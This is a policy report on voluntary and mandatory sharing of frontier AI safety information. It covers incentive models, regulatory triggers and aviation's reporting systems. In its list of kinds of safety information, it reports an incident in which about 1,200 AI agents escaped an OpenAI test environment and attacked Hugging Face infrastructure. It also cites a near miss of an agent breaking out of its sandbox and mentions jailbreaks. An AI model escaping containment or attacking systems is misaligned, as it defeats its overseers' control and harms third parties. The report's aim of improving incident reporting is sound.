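# Voluntary and mandatory sharing of AI safety information, and the conditions for moving from one to the other

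## What safety information is, and why companies hold it back

Safety information is what an artificial intelligence (AI) developer knows about how its systems can fail, be compromised by attackers or cause harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, tend to learn this first because they run the tests and keep the logs. This report examines whether they will share it without a legal requirement, and how governments decide when to impose one.

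### Sharing, reporting and the law

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting by timing, direction and recipient, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Information sharing is continuous and often happens before any harm. A company passes its findings to other companies or to government and expects to hear theirs in return. Incident reporting starts after a defined event, when the company notifies an authority, usually within a deadline, and the information flows one way.

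According to the brief, organisations "will rationally limit what they share" if a disclosure in a sharing forum could trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members have an interest in this argument because a broad reporting law would bind them. But Wei and Heim (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, based on nine safety-critical industries in the United States. They find that systems meant both to learn from accidents and to hold someone accountable for them are rare, because the prospect of a fine deters the candid reports needed for learning.

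Either activity can be voluntary or mandatory. A mandatory regime legally requires companies to disclose information and penalises them if they don't, while a voluntary regime has no penalty for staying silent. A company that notifies a regulator with no power to demand the notice is therefore still acting under a voluntary regime. A hybrid regime combines compulsory reports for serious events with voluntary, protected reports for lesser ones. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose adding a channel for the public, journalists and watchdog groups, because they argue that each channel has gaps on its own.

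### What there is to tell, and whom to tell

The Forum's members have agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Incidents and near misses complete the list.

- A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its behaviour. An example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals.
- A threat is someone's attempt to gain access to a model or tamper with it, together with the traces of that attempt. An example is the set of internet addresses from which a hacking group has tried to steal a model.
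- A dangerous capability is an ability that could lead to large-scale harm. An example is a test before release in which a model produces working attack code against industrial control software.
- An incident is an event that has done harm or broken through a safeguard. In July 2026, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a closed test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.
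- A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could easily have done so. An example is an agent that finds a way out of its test environment, only for a network filter to stop it before it reaches anything.

Near misses probably make up most safety information. Wei and Heim, who count near misses as a kind of incident, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. AI may not follow hospital proportions, but if its proportions are even roughly similar, a law that covers only serious harm will miss most of what there is to learn. This is the main argument for the voluntary half of a hybrid regime.

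Rival developers, governments, affected parties and the public may all receive safety information, but they need different things. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on many others, so rivals need to hear about it. For affected parties, the report gives the example of an image generator that readily produces synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. The suppliers of its training data should then search their collections for real images of abuse, and the makers of applications built on the model should check their own products. A government that learns of new biological or cyber capabilities might run further tests, or impose controls that no company could impose on its competitors.

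In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a rule based on these differences. Developers would give details of current and upcoming training runs only to government, but would share evidence of risks, harms and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. They concede that the line is hard to draw, since a technique for making a model behave safely may also reveal how the company builds its products. Bommasani and colleagues think the public can safely have the general picture, but that the specifics of an unrepaired flaw should go first to whoever can repair it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also leaned towards tiers of disclosure for different audiences.

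### Why a company stays silent

Liability is the reason the literature mentions most often. A company that thoroughly investigates its own accident may produce evidence for a negligence suit against it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes how insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after a loss and suppress forensic findings that could have prevented the next one. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, so the same behavior with AI is a reasonable expectation rather than a finding.

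Concern for reputation similarly discourages disclosure, because the company that reports the most incidents can appear to be the most dangerous. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) argue in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that a developer damages its reputation by disclosing its own incidents, especially if it cannot trust competitors to disclose theirs.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker excuse for withholding safety information than it first appears. A full account of a failure may well expose training methods. But Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company loses little or nothing by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give sensitive commercial information to government at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure.

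Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is the most disputed obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter cooperation on safety, even where the fear has no good legal basis. It notes that Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance in 2024. Mondaq's legal briefing *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (October 2026) reports that current and former US enforcers doubt that AI companies need an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief also said in September 2026 that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind required no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

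Whether sharing safety information raises antitrust concerns seems to depend on the kind of information. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies stated that properly designed exchanges of technical cyber threat information were unlikely to raise concerns. Details of jailbreaks and attackers' addresses seem similar to that kind of information. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily cover coordination over capabilities or release dates. A warning about a dangerous capability can reveal a lot about a rival's next product.

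### Free-riding

Even a company with nothing to fear from courts, customers or regulators may not share safety information, because most of the benefit goes to others.

Suppose one of five developers finds a flaw. It would lose 4 units by reporting the flaw, through legal exposure, embarrassment and staff time, while each of the five, including the one that reports, would gain 1.5. The total benefit would be 5 × 1.5 = 7.5, leaving the group 3.5 better off. But the developer that reports would end up 2.5 worse off, so it stays silent.

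The same calculation applies to the other four when they find flaws of their own. If all five reported one flaw each, every developer would gain 7.5 − 4 = 3.5. A developer that kept quiet while the other four reported would gain 4 × 1.5 = 6, with nothing to subtract. Each developer gains more by keeping quiet, whatever the others do, so none of them reports and none of them gains.

A safe harbour is a legal promise that information reported in good faith will not count, or not fully count, against the reporter. It can reverse a company's decision not to report. Suppose it cuts the company's loss from making a report from 4 to 1. The company now gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 by reporting, and if all five companies report, each gains 6.5. If the safe harbour cut the loss only to 2, companies would have more protection but still would not report, because each company's benefit from its own report is only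 1.5.

A penalty for silence can also lead a company to disclose, if the expected penalty exceeds the 2.5 the company saves by staying silent. A fine of 10 with a one-in-five chance of discovery is an expected penalty of 2, which is too little.

Kolt and colleagues propose a different remedy, reciprocity, in which only developers that contribute information receive any. In the example, a developer that shared nothing would get nothing, and a contributor would gain once at least two others were contributing (3 × 1.5 − 4 = 0.5). With only one other contributor, it would lose 1. Reciprocity can therefore sustain sharing once enough developers contribute, but it gives no company a reason to go first.

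All these sums count only developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. Counting the public's benefit would raise the total above 7.5 but leave the author's 1.5 unchanged.

The example attributes silence to the cost of sharing. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) reaches a bleaker result with a model in which sharing has no direct cost. Two firms each choose how much to spend on protecting their data and what portion of the resulting knowledge to share with the other. Each firm minimises the sum of its security spending and its expected loss from a breach, and what it learns from the other firm makes a breach less likely.

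In the simplest version of the model, knowledge from the partner substitutes directly for a firm's own spending. Suppose that each firm would spend 10 if it worked alone. If each shares half of its knowledge, each needs to spend only about 6.7, because half of the partner's 6.7 makes up the difference. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less. If one firm then stops sharing while the other continues, the other goes back to spending 10. Half of that still benefits the firm that stopped, which now needs to spend only 5. It has saved 1.7 and raised its partner's spending by 3.3. The partner then has no reason to keep sharing, and both return to 10. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms choose their own level of sharing, and nobody provides further incentives, the equilibrium is no sharing.

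The paper also shows that a charge could fix this. Each firm would pay for the other's actual losses and receive a fixed subsidy, so it would treat its partner's breaches as its own. The body running the scheme would have to know every member's potential losses and chance of a breach, which the paper calls an extreme case.

How far the result applies to AI depends on the assumption that a firm spends less on its own protection as it learns more from others. That is plausible for software patches. But a warning that a new class of AI model can help to design a pathogen might lead rivals to test more, which would weaken or reverse the incentive to withhold. The paper's model also leaves out competition. A firm that gains customers from a rival's breach has a further reason to keep quiet, as the authors acknowledge.

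The paper's evidence is thin, but it suggests that companies do hold information back, as expected. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said it notified an information sharing and analysis centre, a type of industry body that the US government had promoted for sharing such information.

### What a regime has to do

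A regime for safety information has to obtain the information, get it to people who can use it, and change what they do.

A legal duty to report does not guarantee that the information will be reported. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with compulsory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. Companies also take advantage of exemptions. Some American states once excused firms from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and Kesari (2023), as summarised by Wei and Heim, found that firms then did not report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen.

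Even when companies are willing to share safety information, it may not reach the people who most need it. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that this can happen when no one is clearly responsible for receiving it, and that warnings sent without context can get lost among trivial ones. A confidential report to a regulator can help a rival whose system has the same flaw only if the regulator is allowed to pass it on.

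Change is the easiest of the three to neglect, since a growing database looks like success. The Forum's brief stresses that acting on reports takes staff, procedures and money, in addition to a mechanism for receiving them. Wei and Heim likewise treat the report as the start of a process that continues with investigation, analysis, a remedy and a check that the remedy works. A duty to report may sometimes change conduct by itself. Kesari found that compulsory reporting of security breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms took more care to avoid breaches they would have to report.

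## How the threat of a mandate changes what companies do

Safe harbours and penalties change a company's incentives to share safety information once they become law, but the prospect of a law can change those incentives earlier, while sharing is still voluntary.

### Persuasion first

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite tried to settle an old dispute over whether persuasion is enough to make companies obey or only tough sanctions work. They proposed that a regulator start with persuasion, punish a company that fails to respond, and relent when it cooperates. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes the measures as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally suspension or loss of the company's licence.

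Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed a pyramid for whole industries. A government first lets the industry regulate itself. If the industry misses its goals, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, in which companies write rules that the state can enforce. The next two levels are direct commands, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic punishment. Moving from voluntary to mandatory sharing of safety information is a move up this pyramid.

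Baldwin and Black raise several objections to escalating gradually from persuasion to punishment. It may not suit catastrophic risks, where the regulator might have to start with some of its toughest measures. Returning to milder measures is hard, because punishment can damage the relationship that persuasion relies on, and a constant threat of punishment can make voluntary compliance impossible. Some companies also hardly respond to regulators, because competition or the culture of their industry matters more to them. Trying to persuade these companies wastes time and money, so it may be more efficient to identify beforehand which companies need firmer treatment.

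The objection about catastrophic risk is weaker for information sharing than for conduct, because a regulator that learns a company kept quiet about a near miss can escalate without waiting for a disaster. The objection about competition is more worrying for AI, since a developer in a hurry to release a model may care little about a regulator's disapproval. On his website, Braithwaite cites a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence among the evidence that responsive regulation works, but deterring crime is different from persuading companies to volunteer what they know.

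### How much a threat can obtain

Economists have studied the same idea as a bargain, mostly in the context of pollution. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) is a standard reference, and its argument can be simplified to a few lines.

Suppose a government asks a company to do something voluntarily that would cost it V. If the company declines, a mandate that would cost it M follows with probability p, and nothing follows with probability 1 − p. Declining therefore has an expected cost of p × M + (1 − p) × 0, or pM. A company that cares only about expected cost accepts when

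V ≤ pM.

If M is 10, the government can get at most 3 from a threat with p = 0.3 and at most 8 from one with p = 0.8. It may get less if the company bargains well.

V is what the company spends, which isn't the same as what the public gets. A company that can choose its own methods may achieve as much by spending 8 as it would by spending 10 under a rigid law, so both sides can gain from an agreement. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), a working paper from a year earlier, found that with a single company a mutually beneficial agreement always exists. How much the company does under the agreement depends on how likely legislation is.

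Lobbying can change that probability. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models it as the outcome of a lobbying contest between environmentalists and polluters. In the example above, if lobbying lowered p from 0.8 to 0.3, the company's expected cost would fall from 8 to 3, so it would be willing to pay up to 5 for the lobbying.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show that a more likely mandate can reduce voluntary effort. Many economists and policymakers have thought that it always increases such effort, and Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who consider voluntary approaches most effective under a strong threat.

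In this model, the industry decides how much to do voluntarily, without anyone offering it a bargain. Campaigners then decide whether to pay for a political campaign that might produce a law. The industry aims to do just enough that the campaign isn't worth its cost.

Suppose the law would require 10 units of effort and the cost of effort equals its square, so complying would cost the industry 100. Campaigners value each unit at 1 and must spend 1 to campaign. They won't campaign if the industry's voluntary effort is at least 10 − 1/p, where p is the chance that the campaign produces a law.

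| Chance of a law (p) | Effort needed to avert a campaign | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 11 | 15 | Makes the effort |
| 0.5 | 8 | 64 | 50 | Does nothing |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 79 | 90 | Makes the effort |

When a law is unlikely, the industry can satisfy campaigners with a little effort. When a law is nearly certain, even a large effort costs the industry less than the law would. Between these extremes, the industry prefers to risk the law being passed.

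The industry pays at most pM in every row, so the result is consistent with the simpler formula. At p = 0.5 it would have accepted 7 units of effort at a cost of 49, but the campaigners would have stayed out only for at least 8. A government able to promise that 7 units would prevent a law could have obtained that effort. Without such a promise, raising the threat from 0.15 to 0.5 reduces voluntary effort from 3.3 units to zero.

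Lyon and Maxwell also find that an industry unsure how easily campaigners can organise may take more voluntary action, to be safe even if organising is very easy. They offer this uncertainty as an explanation for why some American companies cut greenhouse gas emissions while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits.

### When several companies face one threat

When a mandate threatens a whole industry, each company can leave the effort of avoiding it to the others. A company's willingness to cooperate then depends on how much its own refusal would raise the probability of a mandate. Suppose five companies face a mandate that would cost each of them 10. If all five cooperate, there will be no mandate, and if only four do, the probability of one is 0.1. The fifth company will accept a burden of at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 to cooperate, even if the probability would be 0.8 if nobody cooperated.

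However, free-riding doesn't necessarily destroy the agreement. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution. Each earns $100 minus the square of the number of units it cuts. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16, and will otherwise impose a tax of $4 per unit emitted. Under the tax, each company would cut 2 units and keep $64 after paying it.

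If both companies volunteer, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. If only one volunteers, it has to cut all 4 units and earns $84, while the other earns $100. Each would rather be the one that does nothing. But if one company refuses, the other is still better off making the whole cut and earning $84 than paying the tax and earning $64. In the stable outcome, one company makes the whole cut and the industry meets the target.

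The five-developer example showed that a company gains by keeping quiet, whatever the others do, when there is no threat. If a tax is threatened, a company may contribute even when no others do, because its refusal would trigger the tax.

The arrangement is fragile if the regulator wants a larger cut. With a target of 12 units, a company that volunteered alone would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so both companies refusing is also a stable outcome. Even at the easier target the arrangement is inefficient, because the companies together earn $184, compared with $192 before tax if they divided the cut evenly, as the tax would make them do.

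One factory can make up for another's emissions by cutting more of its own, but a developer cannot report a flaw that only its rival knows about. If a government set an industry-wide target for the number of reports, two companies that filed many reports might meet it while a third concealed the most serious incident of the year. A threat to mandate the sharing of safety information therefore probably has to apply to each company separately.

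### Why a mandate needs a way to find out

A threat also depends on what the law would achieve once passed. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, modelled laws that require firms to tell an authority about breaches of their computer security. Reporting costs a firm c, through paperwork and damage to its reputation. If the firm stays silent, an audit uncovers the breach with probability q and the firm pays a penalty F. In its simplest form, the condition for reporting is

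c ≤ q × F.

If reporting costs 4 and the penalty is 10, the chance of discovery has to be at least 40%.

Laube and Böhme's own condition is a little easier to satisfy, because a firm that is caught bears the cost of disclosure (c) as well as the penalty (F). The firm reports when c ≤ q × (c + F), or q ≥ c / (c + F), where q is the chance of discovery. With the same numbers, q has to be at least 4/14, or about 29%. If the penalty only equals the cost of disclosure, q has to be at least 50%.

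If there is no chance of catching a firm that fails to report, no penalty is large enough to make firms report, and this includes the fines in AI laws. Laube and Böhme conclude that a reporting law without audits cannot induce firms to report if reporting costs them anything.

An audit cannot distinguish a firm that concealed a breach from one that never noticed it, which makes it difficult for a government to compensate for rare audits with enormous fines. In Laube and Böhme's numerical examples, firms miss a fifth of their own breaches, so such fines would often hit firms that did not know they had anything to report. Exempting firms that were unaware of a breach would mean a company could protect itself by not looking.

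They illustrate the burden of auditing with the 80,000 or so German firms that have more than 50 employees. If the cost of reporting equalled the penalty, the government would need over 40,000 audits to make reporting worthwhile. Frontier AI developers are so few that the number of audits should not be an obstacle. Their assumption that an audit finds every breach is more doubtful for AI, because an auditor might have to find one bad episode in a vast quantity of logs. If audits found only half of what a company concealed, a 29% chance of discovery would require a 57% chance of an audit.

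A reporting law may not be worth having even if companies obey it. In the model, such a law reduces total costs only if breaches spread easily between firms, reporting is cheap, firms detect most breaches, and the authority turns reports into advice that other firms can use. Laube and Böhme say that evidence for the last condition is lacking. A related paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), finds that a reporting duty can lead firms to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

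Weak detection also makes a mandate less of a threat before it becomes law. Suppose that obeying the mandate would cost a company 10, but that a company hiding information would have only a 5% chance of being caught, in which case it would have to comply and pay a penalty of 30. Evasion would then cost 0.05 × (10 + 30) = 2 on average, so M in the bargaining formula is 2 rather than 10. Even with p = 0.8, the company would accept a cost of at most 1.6 to avoid the mandate.

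### The parts of a trigger

A background threat can be vague. *Legislative threats*, a law journal article, distinguishes explicit threats from implicit ones and considers how commitments and reputation make a threat credible. A trigger is an explicit threat that specifies what will happen and under what conditions. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, study a farm pollution policy that imposes a tax if voluntary efforts miss a preset goal.

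A complete trigger has six elements. The table compares Dawson and Segerson's pollution example with an invented trigger for AI incidents.

| Element | Pollution example | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Total emissions | Share of known serious incidents that the developer reported within three days |
| Threshold | More than 16 units | Less than 80% |
| Who observes | Not specified, as the model takes emissions as known | An agency with access to developers' logs |
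| Review date | None, as companies choose only once | 1 January each year |
| Consequence prepared in advance | A tax of $4 per unit | A reporting law, already drafted, with fines |
| Who decides | The regulator | A minister, who must start the law or explain to parliament why not |

The threat is weaker if any of these is missing. Without a threshold, the two sides can argue indefinitely about whether the voluntary regime has failed. Without a review date, a company can keep asking for another year. If nobody has drafted the law, failure only starts a new round of lobbying, in which the companies can work to reduce p. If several bodies could decide, each can wait for the others.

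Companies have the least hope of escaping an automatic consequence, but it can also take effect for a bad reason. A single careless developer could push the share of reported incidents below 80% and trigger the law even for companies that had reported everything. Leaving the decision to a minister avoids this but makes the threat somewhat less credible. The requirement that the minister publicly explain a refusal is a compromise between the two approaches.

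### When companies control the evidence

The indicator is the hardest element to get right, because the companies often hold the information it depends on. Suppose that a government promises to legislate if developers report more than ten serious incidents in a year. If one report raises the probability of a mandate by 0.05, and the mandate's cost to the company, M, is 10, then reporting adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the company's expected costs. This discourages companies from reporting incidents, and the government may wrongly conclude from a lack of reports that the year was safe.

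If the government will instead legislate when it receives too few reports, companies can still try to avoid a mandate by sending trivial ones.

Fishing regulation is an example of this circularity. According to Baldwin and Black, the English system of catch quotas relied heavily on self-reported catches, and under-reporting was extensive. Inspectors could check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. In 2003 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that the responsible department could not accurately judge whether it needed new methods of enforcement, which a regulator has to judge to know when to move up the enforcement pyramid.

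Regulators can sometimes measure pollution without relying on polluters' reports. For example, an inspector can sample the water in a lake without asking any farmer what ran off the fields. AI has no close equivalent, but victims of an attack, independent researchers and journalists may discover some incidents. If they found 20 serious incidents in a year and developers had already reported 5 of them, the reporting rate could be estimated at 25% without knowing the total number of incidents. That estimate would probably be too high, because developers have the most reason to report incidents that outsiders are likely to find anyway.

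The other solution is to make observation compulsory but keep sharing voluntary, for example by giving an agency a legal right to inspect logs. This requires a small mandate before the government can judge whether it needs a larger one. It also fits the more careful arguments for voluntary approaches. Lyon and Maxwell quote a 2002 survey by Alberini and Segerson, which concludes that such approaches can work when there is a credible threat and "a reliable means of monitoring success".

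### Whether voluntary commitments mature into law or postpone it

Optimists see voluntary commitments as an early stage of law. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, describes a typical sequence. Individual companies first adopt internal policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies and governments then agree on broader commitments, like those made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Practices that prove workable become normal in the industry, and governments can make them binding if too few companies follow them. Legislators who wait for this process have evidence that a rule is workable and are less likely to pass one that backfires.

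Wildeford adds that commitments can gain legal force without a new statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Once most developers follow a safety practice, a developer that neglects it is easier to sue.

Wildeford also gives the case against relying on this sequence. Companies can withdraw from a commitment whenever they like, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Competition tempts each developer to cut corners, and AI may advance too quickly for practices to mature over decades. Waiting for failures to show which rules are needed is also unsafe if one of those failures could be catastrophic. He concludes that commitments are a good beginning, but that governments will soon have to strengthen them.

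The bargaining models give some support to the more pessimistic view. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies make voluntary efforts only to prevent a law. Preventing it may do little harm if the industry voluntarily does 8.9 of the 10 units the law would require, but it does a good deal of harm if the industry does only 3.3. The model also assumes that companies cannot reverse what they have done voluntarily. This is reasonable for a filter on a chimney, but a company can stop sharing information at any time. If it agreed to a burden of 8 when the probability of a mandate was 0.8, it has no reason to bear more than 3 once the probability falls to 0.3. Signing the agreement may itself lower the probability by persuading legislators to turn to other things.

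A commitment therefore seems more likely to lead to a mandate if a review date and a prepared consequence remain in place after companies sign it. The two views also imply different histories. If commitments lead to mandates, later laws should adopt practices that companies had already tried. If commitments delay mandates, laws should arrive late, perhaps after an accident, and draw little on what companies had volunteered.

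Governments can impose requirements before safety practices mature. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) agree that many AI safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them, but assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. They recommend making broad principles compulsory from the start, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and adding specific rules over time. For example, governments might require developers to report serious incidents from the start, then define "serious" more exactly as they gain experience.

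Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that broad principles give developers less certainty than specific rules and cost more to enforce. A company could claim that it honestly thought an incident too minor to report, and a regulator with little expertise would struggle to contradict it. Schuett and colleagues therefore urge governments to build up regulators' capacity quickly. Until that happens, companies that don't report incidents are unlikely to be caught, so they will have little reason to report them.

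## Confidential and compulsory reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was flying towards Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong winds. An air traffic controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach when it was 44 miles away. The captain thought this allowed him to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, although that minimum altitude applied only closer to the runway. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

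The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and landed safely. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew reported the mistake to their employer, which had started a programme that January that accepted anonymous reports and promised not to punish anyone for them. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies the airline as United.

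United doesn't seem to have hidden anything. It contacted the control tower at Dulles and reviewed the chart with several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It concluded that it didn't need to recommend changes to the regulator, and reminded its own crews about minimum altitudes. On its own, the error looked like one captain's lapse. A similar report from a second airline might have suggested a problem with the procedure, but no system existed for combining such reports or warning other airlines.

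However, better sharing might not have prevented the crash. TWA and the US Air Force had already told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". The FAA had known about this confusion for several years without resolving it, and the NTSB listed that failure as a contributing cause.

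### Why the reports go to NASA

At the time of the crash, the FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe procedures around airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet because they feared punishment, and recommended giving them immunity.

In May 1975 the FAA launched a programme that, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, invited pilots, controllers and others to report problems to the FAA itself. This did little to address their fear of punishment, because the FAA could also fine the people who wrote the reports or suspend their licences. Within months the FAA turned to NASA, which had experts on human error but no power to punish pilots and no role in investigating accidents.

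The FAA and NASA signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA funds the system and grants the immunity, while NASA sets its policy and handles the reports. The system is confidential rather than anonymous, so NASA can ask a reporter for more detail. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) covers the first three months, when NASA received 1,464 reports. About 99% of the reporters gave their names, and NASA followed up with more than 150 of them.

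### From a pilot's report to an alert

Anyone can file a report, including mechanics, flight attendants and passengers. Billings and colleagues set out the original procedure, which has these main steps:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
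3. For all other reports, an analyst checks whether the account is complete and may contact the reporter.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter and keeps no record of the name.
5. Analysts classify the report and add it to a database. If it describes an urgent hazard, they also send an alert to the FAA or another organisation that can deal with it.

A person who files a report gets two kinds of protection. FAA rules prohibit the agency from using the report itself to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it may still find that the person broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension. According to NASA, to qualify for the waiver, the person must have filed within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it, and must not have been found in violation in an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years. The waiver covers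 only inadvertent violations, and excludes crimes and accidents.

This makes a report a kind of insurance. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out, and the penalty would be a 60-day suspension. Filing a report takes perhaps half an hour and saves the pilot an average of three days' suspension. In the earlier example with five developers, a safe harbour only reduced what a developer lost by reporting, but here it gives a pilot a reason to report even if they don't care whether anyone else learns from the mistake.

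The immunity apparently did not stop the FAA from enforcing its rules. NASA kept a temporary file of the date, place and type of each incident, without names, so that the FAA could check whether someone had reported it. The FAA made 169 enquiries in the first three months and found a matching report in only 16 cases.

NASA doesn't verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* acknowledges, and it cannot order anyone to act on an alert. One early alert concerned a confusion much like the one that led to the TWA crash. A controller had told a crew to cross a point near Philadelphia at 6,000 feet, and the next controller cleared them to 5,000 feet without meaning to cancel the earlier restriction. The FAA had already reminded controllers to restate such restrictions. After the alert, it issued another notice, and several airlines also acted.

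According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system has received more than 2.3 million reports and generally receives over 10,000 a month. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, a quieter month, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. The other reports can be used in newsletters, training and research.

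### What the law compels

Aviation has a hybrid regime because it added voluntary reporting to an existing mandate. Airlines already had to notify the authorities of accidents before 1974. The voluntary system came later, to collect the near misses that compulsory reporting did not cover. No one had specified in advance what would prompt its creation, and the FAA acted only after a crash.

Today an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the NTSB of an accident or certain serious incidents, including some alerts from collision-warning equipment on board. Air traffic controllers must report specified events to the FAA by the end of their shift, such as a suspected loss of the required separation between aircraft.

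The NTSB investigates independently of the FAA, so it can publicly blame the FAA, as it did for the TWA crash. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot impose them.

### Pooled airline data

Many airlines have their own voluntary reporting programmes, like the one United started in 1974. In a typical programme, a committee of representatives from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews each report. Nobody can use an accepted report as the basis for discipline. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsification.

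Airlines also collect data from flight recorders, which can reveal events that no pilot reported. Since 2008 they have been able to compare their data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, analysts can query airlines' data on private servers together with government records, after identifying details are removed. An airline can see how it compares with the industry without seeing a competitor's records. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

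Airlines share data on the understanding that it will not be used against them. A memorandum described by the Flight Safety Foundation bars its parties from using the data to judge an individual contributor's performance or safety. Even the NTSB can request data only about specific airline accidents, and only with the approval of the programme's executive board. This protection helps the programme obtain data, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a danger before an accident.

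### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River, above the route's 200-foot limit. Even a helicopter flying at that limit over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path.

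Several reporting systems already held accounts of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The table gives the counts from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Source | Period | Close calls | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
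| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| ASRS database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Pilots volunteered more reports per year than controllers filed under a legal duty, although the counts cover different periods and may include several reports of the same event. The ASRS count may also be too low, since NASA describes its online database as holding the most pertinent reports rather than all of them.

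Radar data contained far more encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. That figure includes cases where the helicopter's crew could see the airplane and had agreed to keep clear, so it is not a count of near-accidents. But in 85 of the encounters, more than two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

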